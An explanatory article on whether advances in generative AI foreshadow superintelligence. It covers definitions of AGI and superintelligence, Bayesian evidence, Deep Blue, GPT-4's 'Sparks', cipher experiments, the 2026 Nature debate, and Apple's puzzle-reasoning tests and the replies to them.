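# Do advances in generative AI foreshadow superintelligence? The evidence, and the confusion of generative AI with AI in general

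## What generative AI, AI and superintelligence mean, and what counts as a sign

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines for tasks that require intelligence when people do them, such as playing chess, translating a letter or spotting a tumour on a scan. The term also refers to the machines themselves. Generative AI is one part of the field. Its systems learn the patterns in a large body of data and use them to produce new text, images, computer code or other data. The best-known example is ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Superintelligence, which does not yet exist, would be an intellect far beyond human ability in nearly everything.

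Since 2023, many people have taken the successes of generative AI as early signs that superintelligence is coming, while others call that a mistake. The dispute is hard to settle partly because the evidence is mixed, and partly because people on both sides use "AI" and "generative AI" interchangeably and so credit or blame the wrong technology. Sorting it out requires some definitions and one rule for what makes an event a sign.

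### Generative and general

Machine learning is the part of AI in which a program adjusts itself to examples instead of following rules written out by engineers. Much of it sorts or predicts. For example, a program may estimate the probability that a scan shows a tumour, which is a case of estimating p(y | x), the probability of a label y given the data x. A generative model estimates p(x), the distribution of the data itself, and draws new examples from it. The idea is much older than the present boom. Early in the twentieth century, the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov analysed the sequence of vowels and consonants in *Eugene Onegin*. A Markov chain fitted to a body of text can produce more text of roughly that sort, so it is a generative model, although nobody would call it intelligent.

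A language model is a neural network (a very large adjustable mathematical function, loosely inspired by the brain) that engineers train to predict the next piece of text. A model that predicts well enough can also generate text by picking a likely next piece, adding it to the text and predicting again. This works because the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each given the pieces before it.

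None of this settles how many things a system can do. A narrow system does one task or a small family of tasks, however well. A general one handles a wide range. "Generative" describes how a system makes its output and "general" describes its breadth, and the two properties come apart:

| | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| **Generative** | DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions | ChatGPT |
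| **Not generative** | Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine | No system yet |

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for grading AI systems, lists both image generation and protein structure prediction as examples of narrow capability, though of the two, people usually call only image generation "generative AI". The empty cell in the table reflects what engineers have built so far and doesn't prove that nothing could fill it. But it helps explain why people confuse generative AI with AI in general, since the only systems with much breadth at present are generative.

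### How engineers build a frontier system

The industry calls the most capable current systems "frontier" systems. Laboratories build them in stages and keep many details private, but the outline of a 2026 frontier system is common knowledge.

In the first stage, pretraining, engineers gather a vast amount of text and split it into tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. An algorithm slightly adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers to reduce the penalty, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens. No one enters grammar or geography by hand, but a network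 that has stored the capital of Australia incurs a smaller penalty on sentences about Canberra. The resulting model can continue almost any text in the style of its training data, and some further training on sample conversations and human ratings makes it follow instructions.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Engineers choose tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result, code with a set of tests, or a formal proof that a proof checker like Lean can verify step by step using fixed logical rules. The model attempts each task many times. The checker gives each attempt a reward, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the training algorithm makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable. Pretraining favours text that resembles what people wrote, whereas reinforcement learning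 favours text that leads to a correct answer, so a solution that no person ever wrote down can earn the full reward. The method works best where answers can be checked this way, which is possible for much of mathematics and programming but for little of diplomacy or literary taste.

Last, engineers put the model inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and prompts. When the model's output contains a command, such as a web search or a program to run, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. This loop makes the model an agent, a system that acts over many steps. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, recommends that evaluators test the model and harness together, because the parts are hard to separate and a score for the bare model would not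 represent how the system performs in use. The paper concedes a drawback, which is that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

"Generative AI" is therefore an accurate name for one component of the system. A generative model still produces every word of the output, and it often does the interesting part of the work. But reinforcement learning has shaped that model towards goals that are not in the data, and the harness around it may include search engines, calculators and proof checkers, which are not generative in the relevant sense. The name becomes misleading when people use it to argue that the system only imitates its training data. That describes pretraining fairly well, but it leaves out the system's practice on a great many checkable problems and its ability to run its own programs.

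### AGI and the grid of levels

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches capable humans across most intellectual tasks, but there is no agreed threshold. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. Definitions have multiplied since. In OpenAI's charter, the term means systems that act with a high degree of autonomy and do better than people at most work of economic value. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a table of rival definitions, one of which requires an AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. Most writers would call that superintelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading chatbots were already AGIs because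 they had generality, which the two considered the property that mattered. People who agree about what current systems can do may therefore still disagree about whether AGI has arrived or is decades away, because they define it differently.

The most useful classification is the grid in *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which grades performance and generality separately. Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. The paper reviews nine definitions of AGI and responds to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that breadth is not enough, because a model that can attempt mathematics but is not reliably correct has generality without sufficient performance.

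| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
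| 4, Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none; this cell is artificial superintelligence |

These entries date from the first version of the paper and its update in January 2024, so they are not ratings of present systems, but the table's structure still applies. Deep Blue is three levels above the ChatGPT of 2023 in performance but in a different column, and however much better it became at chess, it would not have moved to ChatGPT's column. Generative systems appear in both columns.

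"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks, though it may do much better on a few. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple code but Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, and therefore Emerging overall. They grade autonomy, meaning how much a system does without a person in control, separately. They judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it, so they don't require consciousness or humanlike thought.

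Morris and colleagues acknowledge the largest gaps in their grid. They do not specify which tasks count as "most tasks" or what share of them a system must master, and they offer no test. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes graded levels of generality instead. According to *Defining AI Agents*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that Morris and colleagues had treated generality as all or nothing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores AGI definitions against a checklist, gives the grid high marks for making generality explicit and for its handling of autonomy, but only partial marks for how it links human percentiles to levels. It also notes that the choice of benchmarks, and any later revision, remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework, which has products to rate.

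Later proposals try to supply the missing test. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) divide intelligence into ten components from a psychological theory of human abilities, weight each at 10%, and add up the scores, with 100% meaning AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that their standard of comparison is a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues also use ten faculties, including memory, learning and social cognition, but would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and would report a profile of its strengths and weaknesses. These comparison groups differ a good deal, and the choice of group can decide whether a system counts as "human-level". For example, a system could beat the median school-leaver at legal reasoning but lose to the median lawyer.

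### Superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined the term as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defined it as an intellect that far surpasses even the most brilliant people in almost every field, from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with others. The paper left open how such an intellect would be implemented. Neither definition requires or excludes a language model or any other generative model.

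Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains" excludes every narrow system, however far it surpasses people. His word "greatly" excludes a machine that is only slightly better than the best human at everything, even though that machine would sit in the bottom right cell of the Levels grid. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses a stricter definition. It reserves "superintelligent" for AI with which neither individuals nor real-world groups of people could compete in any practically important domain, and uses "superhuman" for AI that is merely better overall than the smartest individuals. A company or a scientific community can do things that no member could do alone, so the step from beating the best person to beating the best institution may be large. It may also be quick,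 if AI systems take over the work of improving AI. In either case, evidence that AGI is close is only indirect evidence about superintelligence, and anyone who uses it that way needs to account for the distance between the two.

### When an event is a sign

An event is evidence for a claim when it is more likely if the claim is true than if the claim is false. Let H be the claim that superintelligence will arrive within ten years. (The date is necessary. Without one, "near" can stretch to fit anything.) Let E be some event, such as a machine passing a hard test. Then, by Bayes' theorem,

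odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone gives H a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9, and thinks a machine will pass the test this year with probability 60% if H is true and 20% if it is false. The ratio is 3. If a machine passes, the odds become 3 to 9, a 25% chance. If none does, the ratio is 40% over 80%, or one half, and the odds fall to 1 to 18, a little over 5%. These numbers are invented, but whatever the numbers, anyone who would count a success as evidence for H must count a failure as at least some evidence against it. Even an astonishing feat leaves the odds unchanged if it was equally likely whether H is true or false, because its ratio is 1.

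The hard part is estimating the denominator, which is the probability of this feat if superintelligence is far off. People have badly misjudged that probability before, and the best-documented case is chess.

For most of the history of computing, chess looked like an excellent test of general intelligence. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) describes how widely people took skill at the game as a strong indicator of it. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, called chess "the intellectual game par excellence" and thought that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. According to the Computer History Museum's *Opening Moves*, people hoped that a computer able to play chess might go on to solve other problems that seemed to need human intelligence. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter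 speculated that programs might one day beat anyone at chess, but that they would be programs of general intelligence, liable to grow bored with the game and ask to talk about poetry. If H is now the arrival of general intelligence, his view was that P(E | not H) is close to zero, which would make a machine champion a very strong sign of H.

In May 1997 Deep Blue defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. Its designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), attribute the result to factors including a single-chip search engine, many processors working in parallel, a complex function for scoring positions and a database of grandmaster games. The machine lays out sequences of its own possible moves and the opponent's replies, scores the position at the end of each, and works backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best move. The complete tree for a game is too large to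 search (Ensmenger's averages of 38 legal moves at each of 84 turns give more than 10^130 positions), so the machine stops at some depth and skips branches that cannot affect the choice. Engineers took the terms of the scoring function from chess books, according to design slides from the chip conference Hot Chips. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second on average, compared with two for a human, according to Schaeffer (2001) in *A Gamut of Games*.

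None of those ingredients is general intelligence or a step towards it. Davis made this point in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, after an earlier match that Kasparov won. Deep Blue could not say what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever move to a white one. It could only produce an extraordinarily good next move. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, finding the machine's weakness and playing to it. A year later this was no longer enough for him to win. Davis had allowed for this possibility, but held that a reasoner who can abstract remains far more adaptable than one who cannot.

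P(E | not H) had therefore been high all along, because fast chips and patient engineering were coming whether or not general intelligence was near, and they were enough to win. The victory was good evidence about chess and about what search can do when computing power is cheap, but almost none about the arrival of general intelligence. Ensmenger is even harsher, arguing that the techniques that won tournaments drew researchers away from more productive questions and that computer chess yielded little fundamental theory.

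It is legitimate to revise a test after a machine has passed it if the reason is how the machine passed. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in *Programming a computer for playing chess*, first presented in 1949, that a machine that plays skilfully would force people either to admit that mechanized thinking is possible or to narrow their concept of thinking. People narrowed the concept, and AI enthusiasts have complained about moving goalposts ever since. The complaint has some force. Lowering the ratio merely because a machine has passed, without reference to its method, is special pleading. But if the method turns out to need nothing general, the test was weaker than everybody supposed, and the ratio should come down. Stating in advance what would count helps prevent special pleading, as does a graded scale. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits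 the Levels grid with making it harder to shift a single yes-or-no threshold.

The lesson of Deep Blue also does not automatically apply to language models. Deep Blue was built for one game and could do nothing else. A language model that passes a chemistry examination may also write code and translate Finnish, and that breadth is harder to explain by engineering aimed at a single task. However, developers can train a broad model heavily on the kind of problem that a famous test contains, which makes its score weaker evidence than it seems. Several such scores may also have one cause, in which case they should not count as independent signs.

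### Two directions of confusion

The likelihood ratio helps only if E correctly describes what happened, and loose use of the word "AI" makes that description wrong in two opposite ways.

One mistake is to credit generative AI with what other AI did. Salim (2024), in *What is AI superintelligence?*, mentions that the creators of AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and she classes AlphaFold as a narrow system. A reader who remembers only that "AI won a Nobel Prize", and who thinks of AI as chatbots, may conclude that chatbots are now doing prize-winning chemistry. But AlphaFold belongs in another cell of the table, and its success is very little evidence of how close a language model is to general competence. The same mistake inflates promises about energy, medicine or the climate when a text generator is sold on evidence from forecasting programs.

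The opposite mistake is to treat the limits of generative AI as the limits of all AI. In her article, for example, Salim cites experiments by Apple researchers in which language models had trouble with mathematical reasoning, and infers that superintelligence is not as imminent as many have suggested. This inference skips a step. Bostrom's definition allows for any kind of machine, so a weakness of language models bears on superintelligence only if they are the most likely way to get there soon and the weakness will last. Both premises are arguable. Salim partly supports them by citing the shortage of human-written training data and a paper that calls for a new type of model. Since most of the industry's money has gone into language models, a lasting flaw in them would make an early arrival less likely, but it would not show that AI in general had stopped advancing.

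People can make a smaller version of this mistake about a single system. An experimenter finds that a model cannot multiply two long numbers without tools, and reports that "AI cannot do arithmetic". Given a calculator, the same model gets the product right. Whether that counts as the AI doing arithmetic depends on whether the calculator is part of the system, and people who disagree about this can report opposite results from the same experiment.

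## GPT-4 and the claim of "sparks" of general intelligence

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, researchers at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, published a paper on the model called *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Sébastien Bubeck and his co-authors concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, still incomplete version of AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* credits them with making explicit the claim that language models have a form of general intelligence.

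Bubeck's team tested an early, text-only version of GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it. OpenAI trained the model further, partly for safety, before releasing it. The researchers made up many of their own tasks because published tests might have been in GPT-4's training data. They asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams with code, and its code produced a crude but recognisable one. They then deleted the lines that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to restore it. The new horn appeared on the head, which suggests that GPT-4 had not simply copied a finished drawing. The mathematics tasks included writing a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and the programming tasks included exercises that a practice site had published after GPT-4's training data ended. The researchers also adapted a test of reasoning about other minds that psychologists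 give to young children. In their version, one person puts a file in a shared folder, another moves it without telling her, and the model has to say where the first person will look. GPT-4 correctly named the original folder.

The paper also lists weaknesses. GPT-4 stated falsehoods with confidence, learned nothing lasting from a conversation, contradicted itself and gave different answers when the wording of a question changed. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, point out that a whole section of the paper covers planning failures caused by predicting only the next word. GPT-4 wrote from left to right and could not go back to revise, so it did badly when the start of an answer depended on what came later, as in a poem whose last line must repeat the first line's words in reverse order.

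### The argument from breadth

The claim of "sparks" rests more on the range of GPT-4's abilities than on any single one. Unlike Deep Blue, which was built only to play chess, GPT-4 was not built to draw unicorns, prove theorems or predict where someone will look for a file. If one system can do all of these things, the simplest explanation seems to be an ability that isn't tied to any one task, which is roughly what people mean by general intelligence.

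The step from many successes to one underlying ability is open to doubt even if every test result is sound. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, separate the two ideas. They define a model's generality as its expected score over a whole range of tasks:

E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)],

where f_M(t) is model M's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability of drawing each task. Intelligence, by contrast, would be a hidden trait that produces the scores. Dhar and colleagues think that evaluators should measure generality and can do without the trait. On their view GPT-4's breadth was a real finding, but it doesn't show that a single faculty lies behind it. The formula also makes clear how much depends on Q, the choice of tasks.

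Bubeck's team chose its own tasks, which left it open to the complaint that it had picked the best examples. A system that succeeds on one prompt in five will produce about four successes in twenty attempts, and if only those four are published, readers can't distinguish it from a system that nearly always succeeds. The team did publish failures, and it acknowledged that its method was informal and subjective. But outsiders couldn't repeat the tests because they had no access to the version of GPT-4 the team had used.

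They could not inspect the training data either. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 did not say what the data contained, so nobody outside the company could tell whether a given answer was reasoning or recall. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, one line of response to "Sparks" follows François Chollet, an AI researcher who had argued in 2019 that developers can produce skill with enough training data, even in a system with no general ability to reason. The horn test and the recent programming exercises partly answer this objection by making word-for-word copying unlikely, but GPT-4 may still have trained on similar tasks. It was "not built for any of these tasks" in the sense that no engineer selected medicine or law as a target. But the phrase is misleading, because the web is full of medical and legal text, and some of GPT-4's breadth comes from the range of what people have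 written.

People also tend to read a mind into fluent text. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, argued that the phrase "artificial intelligence" invites people to project human qualities onto algorithms, and so to see stunning performance on some tasks as a prelude to humanlike intelligence in general. Chatbots strengthen this tendency by writing in the first person, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes as remarkably persuasive in suggesting a real intellect and personality. The question about the moved file shows the danger. When a four-year-old passes, psychologists infer that she can represent someone else's false belief, because she is unlikely to have read about the test. A language model has probably been trained on hundreds of discussions of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models do pass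 false-belief tests, but that small changes to a problem can cause them to make mistakes. That is a reason to doubt that a pass means the same thing for a model as for a child, though *Six misconceptions about large language models* warns against the opposite error of treating next-word prediction as proof that models understand nothing.

### Ciphers and probable answers

McCoy and his colleagues chose tasks by asking which ones should be hard for a system that had learned by predicting text, rather than by starting from abilities that matter in people. They predicted that accuracy would depend on probability even where probability is irrelevant.

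Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Every coded message has exactly one correct decoding. But a language model in effect looks for the output that is most probable given the input, and by Bayes' theorem that is the output with the largest value of

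P(input | output) × P(output).

If a model had mastered the cipher, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, so the second, P(output), could not affect the result. An imperfect model gives several candidates some chance, and P(output) then shifts the result towards the one that reads most like ordinary English.

To test this, the researchers took 100 sentences from an online news service, made less likely versions by replacing some of the words, and made very unlikely ones by shuffling the words of those. They ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks in all, varying either how probable the text was or how common the task is on the web. GPT-4's results include these:

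| Task | Comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher with a shift of 13 | probable or improbable answer | 51% or 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | probable or improbable answer | 97% or 53% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | probable or improbable answer | 83% or 2% |
| Forming an acronym | from first letters or second letters | 76% or 3% |
| Sorting words | alphabetical or reverse order | 80% or 32% |

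GPT-4 made the kinds of errors that the theory predicts. When the correct decoding was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", it wrote "own". With a shift of 10, which is rare on the web, it sometimes abandoned the message and produced a famous quotation, in one case the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. It decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2, although the procedure is the same. Shifts of 1 and 3 are common in writing about ciphers (Julius Caesar used 3). Sorting provides a control. Writers mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as its reverse, but they mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers equally well in both directions.

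These results undermine one reading of "Sparks", that GPT-4 succeeds at a task because it has learned a procedure it can apply anywhere. They don't rule out that it had some such procedures. McCoy and his colleagues used the simplest possible prompts, knowing that asking the models to work step by step would raise the scores, and they claimed only that some tasks are harder for these models than others.

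A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated part of the work on o1-preview, one of the first models that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) reports that o1-preview was much more accurate than GPT-4, but that its accuracy still rose with the probability of the answer. On the cipher, it scored 47% for the least probable answers and 92% for the most probable, so its worst result almost matched GPT-4's best. The gap between common and rare tasks nearly vanished on the original tests, and o1-preview scored 99.9% on second-letter acronyms, where GPT-4 had scored 3%. The gap reappeared when the researchers made the sorting lists harder, and o1-preview also produced far more hidden text before some of the rarer answers. Reinforcement learning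 had therefore reduced the dependence on probability without removing it. The model dates from September 2024, and a current agent that can write and run a short program could decode any shift cipher exactly, which is the kind of remedy the researchers suggested.

### Parrots, libraries and markets

The best-known objection to claims like Bubeck's predates GPT-4. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Bender had earlier illustrated the idea with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people, learns the patterns in their messages and begins to answer in place of one of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the octopus can keep up small talk but fails when a good reply depends on circumstances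 it cannot observe.

The objection includes a claim about meaning and a prediction. Johnson, who writes for the University of California, summarizes the prediction this way: systems that only recombine patterns must fail on truly new problems. GPT-4's trouble with rare ciphers fits this prediction fairly well. The o1-preview results count against it, because the model got nearly all second-letter acronyms right even though they are still rare on the web. The claim about meaning is harder to test, and it matters less for superintelligence. Bostrom defined superintelligence by performance, so a system that only recombined patterns would qualify if it outperformed every scientist.

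*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) gives the doubters a more constructive theory. It classes large models with writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, which loses most of the detail but is still useful. A large model does the same for a vast body of text and pictures, and it can also rework the material, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. People mistake the model for an agent for the same reason they talk about what "the market" wants.

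This theory explains both findings of 2023. A library covers many subjects without being intelligent, so GPT-4's wide range of abilities is no surprise. Farrell and his co-authors also expect large models to be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in rare ones, which is the pattern McCoy's team measured. They still consider the technology important, since print and markets, to which they compare it, transformed societies. They also distinguish large models from AI in general. They accept that an artificial system could one day perceive, revise its beliefs and set new goals as people do, and they mention robotics as a field where some researchers are trying to build one, but they think such systems are very far off.

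The weak point is their claim that scaling (adding data and computing power to current designs) will not turn large models into agents. The comparison with libraries describes a model that has learned from human text. It applies much less to one that has also practised on millions of checkable problems, or that runs in a loop with tools and can debug a program. Even if the theory is right about where the models' knowledge comes from, it could still be wrong about what engineers can make of them. In a follow-up quoted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), Farrell conceded that the models had improved on various measures but kept to the theory. In 2026 he and Cosma Shalizi restated it in *AI as Social Technology*, calling it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

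### The 2026 exchange in *Nature*

In February 2026, *Nature* published a much bolder version of the argument from breadth. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that current language models are already AGI by reasonable standards. Their evidence was stronger than GPT-4's crude drawing of a unicorn. Johnson reports that they arrange it in three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation, and a separate group at their university had found that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They hold that the best models have reached the first two tiers,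 and that it would be unfair to demand the third because very few people reach it.

Much of the essay argues that certain traits are not required for general intelligence. It need not be humanlike, or perfect, since people have false memories too. Nor does it need a body that moves or goals of its own, because an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent. The essay also separates general intelligence from superintelligence, which it says people often conflate in this debate. So even if the essay is right, it remains open whether the methods that reached the human level will go far beyond it.

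Some critics objected to the definition. Daniel Story, commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* at the philosophy news site Daily Nous, noted that the essay begins with a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and later dismisses the demand for bodily skills as a bias towards humans. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, objects to the question itself and to the slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen's group has weakened that definition. This part of the dispute is largely verbal, since a system can match an educated person on most tests and still be less reliable than that person in a new job.

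Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also make an empirical case. They argue that developers can train models on material that resembles the tests, and that the same answer can come from different processes. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident verdicts. This difference is serious, but because it shows up in behaviour, it supports improving the tests more than setting them aside. Their economic evidence, an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, is weaker because it is a forecast and depends on how firms adopt the technology as well as on what the technology can do. They also discount the models' solutions to some open mathematical problems as rapid recombination of known techniques,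 but they wrote this before the larger mathematical results of late 2026, so the argument now needs new support.

The deepest disagreement is over whether behaviour is the right evidence for intelligence. Chen and his colleagues say that people infer intelligence in one another from conversation and problem-solving, and that we should judge machines the same way. The philosopher Tim Maudlin answered on Daily Nous that an enormous look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could produce the same behaviour with no intelligence. He added that a shopper can normally recognise fruit at a glance, but should stop relying on looks after learning that skilled people have been making imitations. Similarly, training a system on human text makes humanlike output more likely even if the system has no intelligence, which lowers the likelihood ratio and makes the output weaker evidence.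 But the output may still count for something. A table with a reply for every possible input could not fit in the universe, so a real system that answers new questions well must be using a more economical method. What that method is remains an open question.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, his reply in *Nature*, holds that the question already has an answer. He argues that we have no rival explanation for human thought, but that statistical optimisation of token prediction is enough to explain a language model's output without any appeal to understanding. But this explanation describes only the first stage of how engineers trained the network, not what the network computes when it solves a particular problem. Natural selection similarly explains how brains came about, and nobody concludes from it that people don't think. Bergen, who co-wrote the essay, says that researchers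 still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

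## Apple's puzzle tests and other arguments from failure

The "sparks" debate was mostly about what a model's successes show. In June 2025, six Apple researchers published the best-known argument from failure, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They gave puzzles to reasoning models, which are language models that write out long chains of working before they answer. Once a puzzle became hard enough, the models' accuracy fell to almost zero. Newspapers covered the result as a warning about AI reasoning, and many critics took it as proof that the models don't reason at all.

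The Apple team used puzzles because it distrusted published mathematics tests. People scored higher on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 one, but the models scored lower, possibly because the older problems had leaked into the models' training data. With a puzzle, researchers can raise the difficulty one step at a time without changing the rules, and a simulator can check every move.

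| Puzzle | Task | What makes it harder | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | move a stack of disks to another peg, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | more disks (n) | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | more checkers | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | take n actors and their n agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with a rival's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | more pairs | 11 for three pairs |
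| Blocks World | rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | more blocks | depends on the pattern |

Of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi has the solution that grows fastest as the puzzle gets larger. To move n disks, a player must first move the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, then move the largest disk, then put the smaller ones back on top of it. If T(n) is the number of moves this takes, then T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1. Since T(1) = 1, the sequence is 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on, so T(n) = 2^n − 1. Eight disks need 255 moves and ten need 1,023. The procedure is the same for any number of disks, so in one sense adding disks makes the puzzle longer but not harder.

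The Apple team compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode, with ordinary counterparts that answer more directly. They analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On the easiest puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better, and used less text. On puzzles of medium difficulty the reasoning models did better. On the hardest ones both kinds scored zero. The reasoning models wrote more working as the puzzles got harder, but began to write less near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although most of them had plenty of tokens left.

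Two other findings are harder to explain away. When the Apple researchers put the solution procedure in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, they still failed at about the same puzzle size. The number of moves required also didn't predict failure across puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. The researchers suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which fits what McCoy's team had found about rare ciphers.

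### Replies and replications

The best-known reply, Lawsen's (2025) *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, appeared within days and credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen objected that the Apple team had mistaken limits on answer length for limits on reasoning. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution for ten disks takes some 10,000 tokens, and a 64,000-token allowance runs out at 12 or 13 disks. But the models were failing at around eight. Lawsen acknowledged the gap and argued that models cut their answers short before they have to, citing one that wrote it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

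This explains some failures but probably not most of them. Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, and that cutting an answer short for length would not explain an illegal move that early. They also dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation directly. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. Success still dropped at around eight disks. Results were worse when two copies of the model took turns, with problems from four disks onwards. The pair often made only legal moves but shuffled disks back and forth without finishing.

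Lawsen's second objection was decisive. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, and the Apple team had marked models as failing for not solving those cases. The team withdrew them but pointed out that the models mostly failed starting at three pairs, where a solution exists. When Dellibarda Varela and his co-authors used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. This is less impressive than it sounds, because with four seats one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time, repeating a short routine about a hundred times. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, as Lawsen had also argued.

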